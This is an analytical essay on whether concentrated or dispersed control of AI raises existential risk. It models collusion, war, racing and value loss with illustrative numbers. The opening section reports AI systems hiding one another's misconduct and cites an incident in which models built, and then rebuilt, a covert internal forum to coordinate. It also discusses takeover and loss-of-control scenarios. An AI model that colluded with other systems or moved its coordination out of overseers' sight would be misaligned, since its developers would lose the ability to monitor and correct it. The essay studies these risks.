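### Whether AI systems would keep one another in check

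Many people who favour having many AI systems hope the systems would police one another. An aligned system could notice a rival's deception and warn people about it, even if no human had the skill to detect it.

Mutual checking does work to some extent. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), panels of models reviewed code written by another model, which reduced security flaws by up to 50%. But some kinds of flaw became more common with each round of review, because the model writing the code kept introducing them and the reviewers became overconfident. Different models missed several of the same flaws, so choosing a reviewer from another model family may not solve the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, finds that an auditor from a different family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to correct than an auditor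 from the same family did.

Shared blind spots can undo much of the benefit of having several overseers. Suppose a system tries to deceive its developer, and four other systems each have a 50% chance of noticing. If their failures are independent, all four miss it 6% of the time. If they succeed or fail as a group half the time, and independently the rest of the time, all four miss it 28% of the time.

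The systems might also notice one another's misconduct and conceal it. There is a little evidence that AI models can organise themselves without being told to. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* gives a second-hand account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models created an internal forum to exchange information and coordinate. Researchers removed it and later found that the models had built another. All of these models belonged to one company and were working on the same kind of task, so the incident is weak evidence that systems from rival companies would conspire against their owners.

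Collusion should become harder as the number of systems grows, because a single honest system can reveal the plot. If each system independently has a 30% chance of exposing it, a plot among two survives 49% of the time and a plot among five survives 17% of the time. If there is instead a 50% chance that all five systems behave alike, the plot among five survives 43% of the time. The case for relying on AI systems to check each other is therefore much stronger if developers deliberately train their systems differently.

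### Competition that squeezes people out

People could also lose control without any system failing or conspiring. Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a hypothetical "production web" of automated companies. Firms adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that automate most take business from the rest. Eventually the automated firms trade mainly with one another, too fast for governments to follow. They still sell cheap goods, so legal cases against them are hard to bring. In the end they use up the farmland, water and air that people need to survive.

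Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, but competition leads to the same result. He argues that aligning or shutting down particular systems may therefore not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. Neither Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule nor his best-shot rule covers this case, because there may be no single system whose failure causes the harm or whose success prevents it.

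*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state. It claims that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human labour and thought. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced human workers, people would lose income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence that would follow. In a milder version, people stay rich but decide less and less. In a harsher one, AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either would be an existential catastrophe if it became irreversible.

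This danger is a disadvantage of dispersal that is separate from the risk of accidents. Suppose keeping people in charge of important decisions costs a firm 10% of its revenue. A monopolist with a 40% profit margin can afford it. A firm in a crowded market with a 5% margin can't, unless the law imposes the same cost on its rivals. Concentration removes this pressure to automate, but it also leaves the decision to fewer people, who may choose to automate anyway.

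One objection is that a firm with an aligned AI could join the production web, be as efficient as the others and still spend its profits on what its shareholders want. If every firm did this, shareholders at least would keep their influence. This is a good objection to the claim that competition must end in human extinction. But people who own no shares would be less protected, and firms could still damage air and water that nobody owns.

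*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. It suggests that people might notice the loss and use their remaining power to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion in favour of further automation. That reply is weaker if people react early, when they still have most of their bargaining power.

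People can hand decisions to AI without losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they may keep the right to overrule AI systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes an existential catastrophe only if these disappear for good. Having several suppliers might help, because a government can more easily reject an AI system if it can switch to another.

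### If every builder loses control

All of these arguments assume that the number of systems matters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, and that everybody will die as a result. They think nobody can choose an AI system's goals, because developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece. They also argue that a superintelligence would pursue its goals too skilfully for humanity to resist, and that very few possible goals would allow people to survive.

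If each AI system is almost certain to fail, concentration has little effect on the risk of losing control. Suppose each system has a 99% chance of failing. With five independent systems, the chance that at least one fails is almost 100%, and the chance that all five fail is still 95%. Concentration also has little effect if AI is very safe. If each system has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of five fails is only 0.5%. The number of systems matters most between these extremes. If each has a one-in-three chance of failing, going from one system to five raises the chance of at least one failure from 33% to 87%.

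Even if the risk of losing control were the same with one AI system or many, the distribution of power would still matter to Yudkowsky and Soares. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it may be easier to get five developers to stop than fifty.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the less extreme claim that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, and that even near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because rare failures add up over millions of uses. This too could make the curve flat. If one use in ten million went wrong and people used AI a billion times a day, there would be a hundred failures a day, whether everybody used one model or five models shared the users. Most of these failures would be harmless, so the argument bears on existential risk only if a single failure could start something that nobody can stop.

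Critics of the flat-curve position deny that imperfect training makes catastrophe certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that more resources and freedom of action could help a system achieve many goals, but whether it seeks them depends on the system and its constraints. A capable AI therefore need not seek power or resist correction. Even a misaligned system would have to get past monitoring, containment and human intervention, each of which can lower the risk. Buterin's case for stronger defences and Forethought's estimate of under 10% for a catastrophe from misaligned AI both assume some version of this argument.

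Critics also expect developers to learn from weaker systems and correct their methods before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these lessons may not apply to superintelligence, because a system that can't yet take over differs from one that can, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt. Experiments on today's models can't settle whether the lessons will apply.

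The number of systems matters less, but still matters, to somebody who gives some credence to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and each system has a 99% chance of failing, and a 70% chance that they are wrong and each system has a 10% chance of failing. In a weakest-link problem with independent failures, going from one system to five would raise that person's estimate of the risk from 37% to 59%. That is an increase of 22 percentage points, compared with 31 for somebody who dismisses the position entirely.

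## The number of people in power and the value of the future

Even if humanity avoids war, tyranny and loss of control, its future could be far worse than it needed to be. The people who decide how to use the future's resources might have poor values, or might fail to cooperate on the things they all care about. Both problems depend partly on how many people make these decisions.

Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the probability that humanity survives this century by how good a surviving future would be, as a fraction of the best feasible one. If survival has a probability of 80% and a surviving future is worth 10%, the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. If the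 probability of survival were also 10%, the two gains would be equal.

Forethought counts any future worth close to nothing as a failure to survive, including one in which AI systems with worthless goals rule over living people. Bostrom's broader definition of existential catastrophe also covers flawed realisation, such as a civilisation that survives but can never rise above 10% of its potential. Under his definition, the number of powerholders affects existential risk itself.

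*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people that could still lose most of its potential value by leaving other galaxies empty, treating digital minds badly, or banning the most valuable experiences. The paper measures value with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best one and extinction. Many people would never gamble the common-sense utopia on those terms. In their view, it is already close to the best feasible future, and the number of powerholders matters much less once a society like that is secure.

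### Agreement and moral trade

If everyone who thought carefully enough ended up with the right values and acted on them, one ruler would do as well as a billion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this wouldn't happen, though a surprising number of people who read drafts believed it would. The paper's reason is that people start from different intuitions and would choose different ways of reflecting. Small differences could grow as they reflected further, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. And someone who learned the right values might not want to follow them.

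When people can't agree, trade may still help. In *Moral Trade*, Ord uses the term for exchanges that leave both parties thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, someone who cares about recycling might stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter starts to recycle. On a larger scale, people with ordinary tastes could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave the other galaxies to a minority who want as many flourishing lives as possible, which would give both groups nearly everything they want.

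Such bargains are harder to find when both sides' values are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. If two people with linear values each own a galaxy, a compromise can at most double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal according to a hundred different value systems.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone could threaten to create things that others hate unless those others hand over resources. If people carried out threats using 1% of all resources, and bad things mattered 100 times as much as good ones, the future would contain more harm than good. MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, estimates that a future in which humanity survives would achieve 5–10% of its potential value, partly because of these obstacles to trade.

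Concentrated power is another obstacle, since a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values to trade on behalf of.

### Where the numbers come from

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates that about 10,000 to a million powerholders would give the best chance of a near-best future, if they differ from one another as much as randomly selected living people do. The estimate combines several simple models, each with its own range.

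| Effect of adding powerholders | Range over which it matters | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone strongly motivated by the right values is present | Up to about 1 million | Others are willing to trade |
| People can jointly fund what they all value | Up to about 1 million | Large groups can coordinate |
| Equals challenge one another's views | From 1 to between 10 and 100 | Powerholders talk to one another |
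| Someone develops a rare moral insight | Up to about 10,000 | Others take the insight seriously |
| Someone wants to destroy everything (harmful) | Up to about 100 million | One person is able to do it |

The first model has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life in or near the Milky Way and care little about the rest. An auction of space would therefore leave the distant galaxies to the bodhisattvas and rivals. If $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals have the same resources on average, the future's value is a fraction $B/(B+R)$ of its potential.

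A small group of powerholders will probably include no bodhisattvas, and each additional powerholder is another chance to include one. Once there are plenty of both bodhisattvas and non-bodhisattvas, adding more powerholders makes the split between them more predictable but doesn't improve it on average. Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses: 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Because the rate is so uncertain, each tenfold increase in powerholders adds roughly the same expected value, until there are enough to include a bodhisattva even on the lowest estimate.

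Rivals may be much more common than bodhisattvas. If one powerholder in ten were a rival and one in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas would get only about 0.1% of the distant galaxies, no matter how many powerholders there were.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

In a world full of rivals, people could still benefit from pooling their resources. Suppose that each of $N$ people gets a value of 1 from a dollar spent on a private project, and a value of $m$ from a dollar spent on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Nobody would fund the shared good alone if $m$ is below 1. But if everyone agrees to contribute a dollar, each gives up a value of 1 and gains $mN$. The deal is worthwhile when

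$$mN \ge 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \ge \frac{1}{m}.$$

If there are a million people and $m$ is one in a thousand, each ends up with a thousand times as much value as before. Forethought guesses that $m$ lies between one in a million and 1, with every power of ten equally likely. Under that guess, the chance that a group is large enough is 17% for ten people, 50% for a thousand and 100% for a million.

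Paul Christiano's post *Moral public goods* imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. No noble cares enough about the peasants to give them money on his own, but a tax that takes a dollar from him also takes a dollar from each of the other 999, so every noble may prefer the tax. Christiano concludes that force is an "active ingredient" in such schemes, because each noble would do even better if the others paid and he didn't.

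Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* reaches a similar conclusion. It favours distributing power widely, together with a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for, and warns against millions of independent territories that nobody can force to contribute. Voluntary contracts may not be enough to fund these goods, even with help from superintelligence, because people might, for example, alter their own minds to stop valuing a good and so avoid paying for it.

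Spreading power more widely can also leave less for shared goods. Suppose the world has $100 trillion, and everyone spends their first $8,000 on themselves and the rest on shared goods. Ten billion people with $10,000 each would spend $20 trillion on shared goods, whereas a dictator with the same tastes would spend almost the whole $100 trillion. If people instead always spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods, as many seem to do today, the total doesn't depend on how many people hold power or how well they can coordinate.

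A larger population might also prefer to fund less universal goods. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 and a dollar spent on a good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. A deal with a billion fellow nationalists raises the first value to 10 million, while a deal with all ten billion people raises the second to only 1 million, so the nationalists make their own deal.

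A more speculative idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, could make it much less important how many people hold power on Earth. Someone who accepts it treats their own choice as evidence of what similar minds in unreachable parts of the universe will choose. A dictator who reasoned this way might fund widely shared goods even with no one to trade with, because doing so would be evidence that a vast number of others were doing the same.

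### Better reflection among equals

A sole ruler may have nobody to argue with except flatterers who depend on him. Forethought expects most of the benefit of debate to come from the first ten to a hundred powerholders, or from having several ideologically different groups instead of one. It might therefore be less bad for an AI company and a head of state to seize power together than for either to seize it alone. But the powerholders might never argue with each other if each talks only to friends and agreeable AI systems.

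A larger group is also more likely to include someone who champions a rare but important moral insight. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) recounts a similar argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions, because a few of these may be real advances. People without power could develop such insights too, but they might lack access to the best AI systems, and those in power might ignore them.

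Forethought expects this benefit to stop growing at about 10,000 people. A group that size would probably include a "superreflector", someone who tells AI systems to build the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. Adding more people to champion particular values would then make little difference.

### Adding people who would destroy everything

The case for fewer powerholders is that a larger group is more likely to include a "destroyer", a person who might set off a wasteful race to grab space or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe. Some destroyers might want this outcome, and others might threaten it to extort concessions. The same reasoning applies to misuse of dangerous capabilities today.

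Forethought adds destroyers to the bodhisattva model in words and a chart. The formula below is a reworking of that description. Let $p$, $q$ and $d$ be the rates of bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers, all of them small. The probability that $N$ independent powerholders include no destroyer is about $e^{-dN}$, and the probability that they include at least one bodhisattva or rival is about $1 - e^{-(p+q)N}$. When they do, the bodhisattvas' average share is $p/(p+q)$. Multiplying the three together gives the expected value:

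$$E(N) \approx \frac{p}{p+q}\left[e^{-dN} - e^{-(p+q+d)N}\right].$$

Another powerholder helps as long as the second exponential is shrinking faster than the first. The two rates are equal when $d\,e^{-dN} = (p+q+d)\,e^{-(p+q+d)N}$, so the best number is

$$N^* = \frac{1}{p+q}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p+q+d}{d}\right).$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both one in 10,000, the best number of people in power is about 26,500 when one person in a million is a destroyer, and about 5,500 when one in 10,000 is. The table shows the expected value as a percentage of the best feasible future.

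| Powerholders | No destroyers | One in a million | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.002% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% | Almost 0% |

Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that the rate of destroyers lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with every power of ten equally likely. If we average over that range and keep $p$ and $q$ at one in 10,000, the peak is at about 18,000 people. Forethought's own estimate, which also allows for uncertainty about $p$ and $q$, is about 10,000.

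The value of the future therefore rises and then falls as the number of people in power grows. The rise is more robust than the fall, because going from one powerholder to a thousand helps in all three columns.

### Testing the assumptions

The decline on the right depends almost entirely on one person being able to destroy everything. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, since the other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. If there is only a 10% chance that a lone destroyer could succeed, and one person in 10,000 is a destroyer, the best number of powerholders rises from about 5,500 to about 29,000, with an expected value of 45.1%. Giving power to all eight billion people would lower that only to 45.0%.

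The model also treats powerholders as independent draws from humanity, but people who seize power together are more likely to be colleagues with similar backgrounds. If powerholders came in groups of a hundred people with identical values, 26,500 independent draws would require about 2.65 million people. Those who seek power may also have worse values than average, in which case $p$ would be lower and $d$ perhaps higher. Forethought considers the lack of independence an especially serious problem for small groups and a lesser one for broad groups, such as the owners of capital.

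The left side of the curve rises mainly because of trade. On average, a random group of any size has the same fraction of its power in good hands. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) pointed out that a smaller group only makes this fraction more variable. This variability lowers the expected value of the future if the first few per cent of power in good hands achieve more than later ones, as they do when easygoers trade away distant galaxies for little in return. MacAskill agreed that this was the intended argument, and Moorhouse added that the amount of harm might also grow with the number of actors.

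If everybody's values were linear and incompatible, there would be no easygoers to buy from. Every powerholder would be a bodhisattva or a rival, so $p + q$ would equal 1. The expected value would be $p$ regardless of the number of powerholders, making the curve flat, unless people shared some goal they could fund together. The curve would also be close to flat if a majority banned whatever the bodhisattvas wanted to create, because a more diverse group of powerholders wouldn't help if the bodhisattvas among them couldn't act on their values.

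Forethought assumes that the correct moral view is linear in resources. If it has diminishing returns, the case for many powerholders is probably stronger, because it matters more that somebody with the right values has at least some power. Forethought also warns that its numbers are very sensitive to guesses about how common each kind of person is. Its best guess is that the optimal number of powerholders is higher than its models suggest, partly because the models leave out fairness, the illegitimacy of most ways of concentrating power, and the kind of person who tends to succeed at concentrating it. It still concludes that preventing takeovers by small groups is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

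People who value an equal say for its own sake have a more basic objection. If 26,500 people decided the future, about one person in 300,000 would have a say, and the rest would have a legitimate complaint even if the decisions turned out well. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) raises a related concern that the leading ways of giving AI systems values don't make their answers to controversial moral questions politically legitimate.

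This objection is weaker against some ways of reaching the same number. The model's random draws resemble a lottery more than an oligarchy, and an assembly chosen by lottery from the whole world would at least give everyone an equal chance of a seat. A democracy could also keep eight billion people in power while banning the few actions that could destroy everything. The ban would remove most of the model's reason for preferring a smaller number, but somebody would need enough power to enforce it.

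## Adding the channels together

As power over AI concentrates, some of the seven channels become more dangerous, some become less dangerous, and a few do one and then the other. Finding the overall effect on existential risk requires a way to combine them. The result depends heavily on the shape of each channel's risk curve, and even a simple model can produce more than one safe level of concentration.

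### From hazards to a probability

Let $h_i$ be the cumulative hazard from channel $i$ over some fixed period, such as the next fifty years. Humanity gets through that channel with probability $e^{-h_i}$. If the channels are independent, the probability of getting through all of them is the product of these probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The probability of an existential catastrophe is therefore

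$$P = 1 - \prod_i e^{-h_i} = 1 - \exp\Big(-\sum_i h_i\Big).$$

Webster (2018) derives the same rule in *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* for anything that can fail by several routes, such as a car with many parts. If one route is much more likely than the others, the total probability of failure is close to the probability of failure by that route.

Adding probabilities instead of hazards works only when the probabilities are small. If three channels would each cause a catastrophe with probability 50% on their own, their probabilities add up to 150%, which is impossible. Each channel has a hazard of 0.69, so the total hazard is 2.08 and the total probability is 87.5%.

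The steps within a channel combine differently. Suppose a coup needs a disloyal AI system in the army (20%), an inspection that misses it (30%) and officers who do nothing (50%). If these are independent, the probability of a coup is the product, 3%. Mistaking the steps for separate channels would give 72%.

### Two opposed channels

Consider a model with invented numbers, in which $n$ equally powerful actors control advanced AI. Seizure of power contributes a hazard of $0.30/n$, and racing and misuse together contribute $0.02n$:

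$$H(n) = \frac{0.30}{n} + 0.02n.$$

The seizure term falls fastest at the start, since going from one actor to two halves it. This fits the forum post *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which distinguishes the danger of a single dominant project from that of centralisation in general, and suggests that having several projects could remove quite a lot of the concern. The other term assumes that each new actor adds as much danger as the last. Webster's cancer model makes the same assumption about stem cells, any one of which could start the disease.

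If we treat $n$ as continuous, the total is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{0.30}{n^2} + 0.02 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.30}{0.02}} \approx 3.9.$$

The best whole number of actors is four, which gives a hazard of 0.155 and a 14% probability of catastrophe. The probability is 27% with one actor and 21% with ten.

The best number of actors is $\sqrt{A/B}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two coefficients, 0.30 and 0.02. Quadrupling $A$ therefore doubles the best number, to 7.7, and quadrupling $B$ halves it, to 1.9. Two people whose estimates of the danger of dictatorship differ by a factor of four would disagree about the best number by a factor of two. Having twice or half the best number raises the total hazard by only 25%.

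Lowering a coefficient may help more than finding the best number of actors. If good safeguards cut $A$ from 0.30 to 0.10, a monopoly would have a hazard of 0.12, lower than the hazard with four actors and no such safeguards. Forethought also argues that improving either arrangement may matter more than choosing between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on things like accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

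### Adding war

Now suppose that each actor is a great power, and that war adds a hazard of 0.20 with two actors, 0.10 with three, 0.05 with four and 0.03 with five or more. War adds no hazard with one actor, which has nobody to fight. These numbers are also invented, and the historical record is compatible with several other patterns.

| Actors | Seizure of power | Racing and misuse | War | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
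|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.320 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.390 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.260 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.190 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.200 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.260 | 23% |

Breaking up the monopoly at first makes the world more dangerous. The risk rises from 27% to 32% with a second actor, then falls to a minimum of 17% with five. A government that could create only one rival should leave the monopoly alone, while a government that could create four should go ahead. (The table compares settled worlds, so it leaves out the danger of moving from one to another.)

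Going from one actor to two lowers the hazard from the other channels by 0.13, so risk rises only if the hazard of war between two actors is fairly large, above 0.13.

A curve is convex if it never bends downwards, which here means that each additional actor raises the hazard by at least as much as the one before, or lowers it by no more. Any sum of convex curves is also convex and so has a single valley, though its lowest point may be at one end. Both $0.30/n$ and $0.02n$ are convex. The war term is not, because it rises by 0.20 with the second actor and falls by 0.10 with the third. Adding a term like this can give the total several valleys, as it does here at one actor and at five.

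The sum of the channels can have more than one valley even if each channel has only one. For example, if one hazard dips sharply at two actors and is flat everywhere else, and another does the same at eight, their sum has valleys at both two and eight.

### A U-shaped curve in banking

Economists have found a similar relation between the number of banks and the risk that a bank fails. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) models banks that compete to lend to entrepreneurs, who choose how risky their projects will be. More banks mean lower loan rates, which has two opposite effects.

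Borrowers who pay less interest keep more of their profit if they succeed, so they choose safer projects and default less often, which makes banks safer. But banks also use the interest from borrowers who repay to cover losses on those who don't, and lower rates reduce that income. In the model, the effect on borrowers tends to be larger when there are few banks, and the loss of income is larger when there are many. The risk of bank failure therefore generally falls and then rises as banks enter the market.

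In a made-up example, a bank with no capital of its own has made 100 equal loans. It earns $5 on each loan that is repaid and loses $45 on each default, so it can survive ten defaults. If competition cuts its earnings to $2 on each repaid loan, it can survive only four. Cheaper loans might reduce the expected number of defaults from four to three, but the bank would still be more likely to fail than before.

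The U shape also depends on defaults being imperfectly correlated. If all the loans succeeded or failed together, no realistic cushion would save the bank when they failed. Only the effect on borrowers would remain, so more competition would always make banks safer.

The method is the main part of this that applies to AI. Martinez-Miera and Repullo derived the U-shaped curve, rather than assuming it, from two effects whose relative size changes as the market grows. A similar derivation for AI would be more convincing than the invented coefficients above. Some of the content also applies, since thin profits can limit what an AI firm spends on safety, much as they limit a bank's cushion against losses.

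The banking model doesn't establish where the minimum lies for AI, or even that there is one. It includes nothing like a war or a coup, and it concerns the failure of individual banks, which an economy can usually survive, whereas a single existential catastrophe is final. Banks have also failed often enough for researchers to test the theory. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina tested it on Spanish data in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (2013). They found support for a non-linear relation when they used standard measures of market concentration. When they measured banks' power over prices directly, the results for loans better fitted an older theory, in which less competition makes banks safer. If the shape of the curve depends this much on the measure in an industry with decades of records, nobody should expect to infer it from the short history of AI.

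### When the channels are not independent

The rule for adding hazards assumes that the channels are independent. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, explains what can happen when they aren't. He imagines that an object starts with an unknown reserve of resistance and fails when the cumulative hazard uses it up. If each danger draws on a separate, independent reserve, the hazards add. If they all draw on the same reserve, only the largest hazard matters, because an object that can withstand the worst danger can withstand the rest. When dangers are positively related, the probability of failure is somewhere between these cases:

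$$1 - e^{-\max_i h_i} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\sum_i h_i}.$$

Humanity's shared reserve might be the competence of its governments. Governments that could foil a coup might also be good at avoiding wars and catching terrorists. For two actors in the table above, the probability would be between 18% and 32%.

This affects the conclusion about breaking up a monopoly. If only the largest hazard counted, the risk would be 26% with one actor, 18% with two and 8% with four, so going from one actor to two would reduce the risk. The rise from 27% to 32% therefore depends on the hazards being at least partly separate.

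Some kinds of dependence make the total larger than the sum. In another of Singpurwalla's examples, two hazards combine as $h_1 + h_2 + \theta h_1 h_2$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. In the two-channel model, the product of $0.30/n$ and $0.02n$ is always 0.006, so the extra term would raise the risk slightly for any number of actors and leave the best number unchanged.

Channels can also be related through a common cause. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race between the United States and China would raise the risk of a rival overtaking the country that started the race, of war, and of humanity losing control of AI. Suppose a race worsens three channels, each with a hazard of 0.1 if the race is mild and 0.5 if it is fierce, and that mild and fierce races are equally likely. The probability of catastrophe is then 26% in a mild race and 78% in a fierce one, which averages to 52%.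 Adding the average hazards instead gives 0.9, or a probability of 59%, which is too high. When an unknown factor affects several channels, it is better to calculate the total probability for each possible value of that factor and then average the results.

The channels can also interact. A race may give a group a motive to seize power, because it fears what its rivals would do if they won. Suppose this fear doubles the seizure hazard whenever there are at least two actors. Without a war term, the total hazard is then 0.32 for one actor, 0.34 for two and 0.22 for five. This interaction alone produces a hump, even though each original curve was convex.

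Interactions between channels make it hard to say how much of the risk each one causes. *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) points out that if risks are dependent, removing one changes the hazard from the others. In the example just given, a treaty that ended the fear would also halve the seizure hazard, so anyone who attributed all of that hazard to ambition would underestimate how much the treaty reduces the risk.

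Gan's racing model has the same problem. With three developers, ending the contest for the commercial prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if this change comes first. It closes only 39% if developers already take into account the full hazard from their own research.

A catastrophe in one channel can reduce the danger from another. Participants in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* considered whether a successful coup would lower the remaining risk of an AI takeover by ending the race inside the country. One replied that this would help, but that reckless competition between countries would probably continue. The question matters mainly for a coup in a single country, which might be only a step towards something worse, because a lasting world dictatorship would already be an existential catastrophe.

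### When the best number is at an extreme

An intermediate number of actors is best if going from one actor to two lowers the total hazard and going from $m-1$ to $m$, the largest feasible number, raises it. In the two-channel model, the first condition holds if $A$ is greater than $2B$, and the second holds if $A$ is less than $m(m-1)B$. With $A$ at 0.30 and $B$ at 0.02, the first condition holds, so a monopoly is never best. But if only three actors could afford to build frontier AI, $m(m-1)B$ would be 0.12, so the second condition would fail and it would be best to have all three.

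These conditions guarantee that risk is lowest at some intermediate number of actors, but they aren't necessary. When war is included, going from one actor to two raises the risk, yet risk is still lowest with five.

The safest number of developers depends heavily on how quickly racing gets worse as developers are added. Gan's main calibration gives hazards of about 0.06 for one developer, 0.76 for two, 1.39 for three and 1.66 for four. If these figures replaced $0.02n$ in the two-channel model, a monopoly would be safest unless its seizure hazard were above about 1.4, equivalent to a 75% chance of a takeover. This shows that an intermediate number of developers can lose its advantage when the first competitor brings most of the harm, but it isn't a general case for monopoly, because the calibration assumes a very dangerous race.

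The answer also depends on how bad each catastrophe would be. Let $w_i$ be the severity of a catastrophe in channel $i$, with extinction at 1. If the hazards stay in the same proportions throughout the period, the probability that channel $i$ strikes first is its share of the total hazard multiplied by $P$. The expected loss is therefore

$$L = \left(1 - e^{-H}\right)\frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{H}.$$

A commenter in *AI-enabled coups* observes that anyone who thinks a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should be careful about measures that prevent coups, because some of them could make an AI takeover more likely. Others could reduce both dangers. For example, a government that feared coups might require many more alignment audits. In the two-channel model, monopoly is the best arrangement if dictatorship has a weight of 0.1, or any weight below about 0.16, and every other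 catastrophe has a weight of 1.

When war is included, the best number of actors jumps from five to one once the weight on dictatorship falls below about half, because the combined risk is higher at the numbers in between. Two people who agree on every probability but differ slightly about how bad a dictatorship would be could therefore recommend opposite policies. Someone who thinks a cruel and permanent regime would be worse than extinction would use a weight above 1, which favours dispersal.

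The value of the futures in which no catastrophe happens can enter the same sum. If such a future is worth $V(n)$, and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value is

$$e^{-H(n)}\,V(n) = e^{-(H(n) - \ln V(n))},$$

so $-\ln V(n)$ acts like one more hazard. If having five actors instead of one doubled the value of a surviving future, this would be worth as much as lowering the hazard by 0.69, which is more than the total in any row of the table. But the number of actors isn't the same as the number of powerholders, since many people could share control of a single project.

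The difficulty of alignment can raise or lower the safest number of actors. Suppose that one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe and that each actor's system adds the same hazard. In the model with war, the safest number is five if this hazard is very small, four if it is a little larger, and one if it is above about 0.04 per system. If a single aligned system could protect everyone, more systems would reduce the danger, and the safest number would rise.

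If alignment is so hard that nearly every builder loses control, the extra hazard is large whatever the number of actors. Adding 2.0 to the hazard in each row of the table gives a risk of 90% with one actor and 89% with five. Five is still the best number, but it barely lowers the probability of catastrophe. The chance of survival is about 14% higher with five actors than with one, the same relative gain as without the extra hazard.

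### How the measure of concentration changes the curve

So far all the actors have been equally powerful, which makes most measures of concentration interchangeable. Plotting risk against $1/n$ instead of $n$ would reverse and stretch the curve, but the safest point would still represent the same world. When actors are unequal, different measures can rank the same worlds differently by concentration.

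Suppose the seizure hazard is 0.30 multiplied by the largest actor's share of AI power, while racing and misuse together still contribute 0.02 for each actor. When all the actors are equal, this is the same as the two-channel model. Two equal actors have a total hazard of 0.19. Four actors with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% have a total hazard of 0.29, because the leader is stronger and there are more actors to race or misuse AI. The effective number of actors is about two in both cases, but the probability of catastrophe is 17% with the two equal actors and 25% with the four unequal ones.

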